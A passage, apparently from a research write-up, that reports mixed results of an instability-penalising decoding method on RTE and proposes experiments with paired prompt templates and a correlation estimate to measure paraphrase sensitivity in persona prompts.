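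The results were mixed, even though they are the best accuracies the method reached. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the method raised LLaMA2-13B-chat from 37.6% to 53.1% but lowered Flan-T5-11B from 87.0% to 82.3% with the same kind of prompt. It worked best with prompts that contained no instruction. Lu and colleagues also point out that the repeated passes make it impractical when answers are needed quickly. These results don't test averaging over persona prompts, but they show that penalising instability can remove correct answers along with fragile ones.

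An experimenter who wants to measure paraphrase sensitivity, not remove it, could vary the wording between runs, which would take less computation than varying it inside the decoder. They could write five templates, fill each with the target persona and with the reference persona, and test all 25 combinations at several values of α. The two prompts would share a template in five of these combinations. If shared wording cancels as the derivation implies, results should vary less among these five matched pairs than among the mismatched ones, and the difference should grow with α. The experimenter should score both the trait and something the persona is not meant to change, such as the accuracy of a sum, where the extra noise ought to appear.

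A smaller experiment can estimate the correlation ρ in the formula without generating any text. The experimenter runs the model on a fixed set of neutral answers under all ten prompts and measures how much each change of template shifts the gap between the most likely tokens, once with the target persona and once with the reference persona. ρ is the correlation between these two sets of shifts. A value near 1 would mean that a shared template is enough, while a value near 0 would mean that the shifts are unrelated and only averaging over wordings could reduce the noise.
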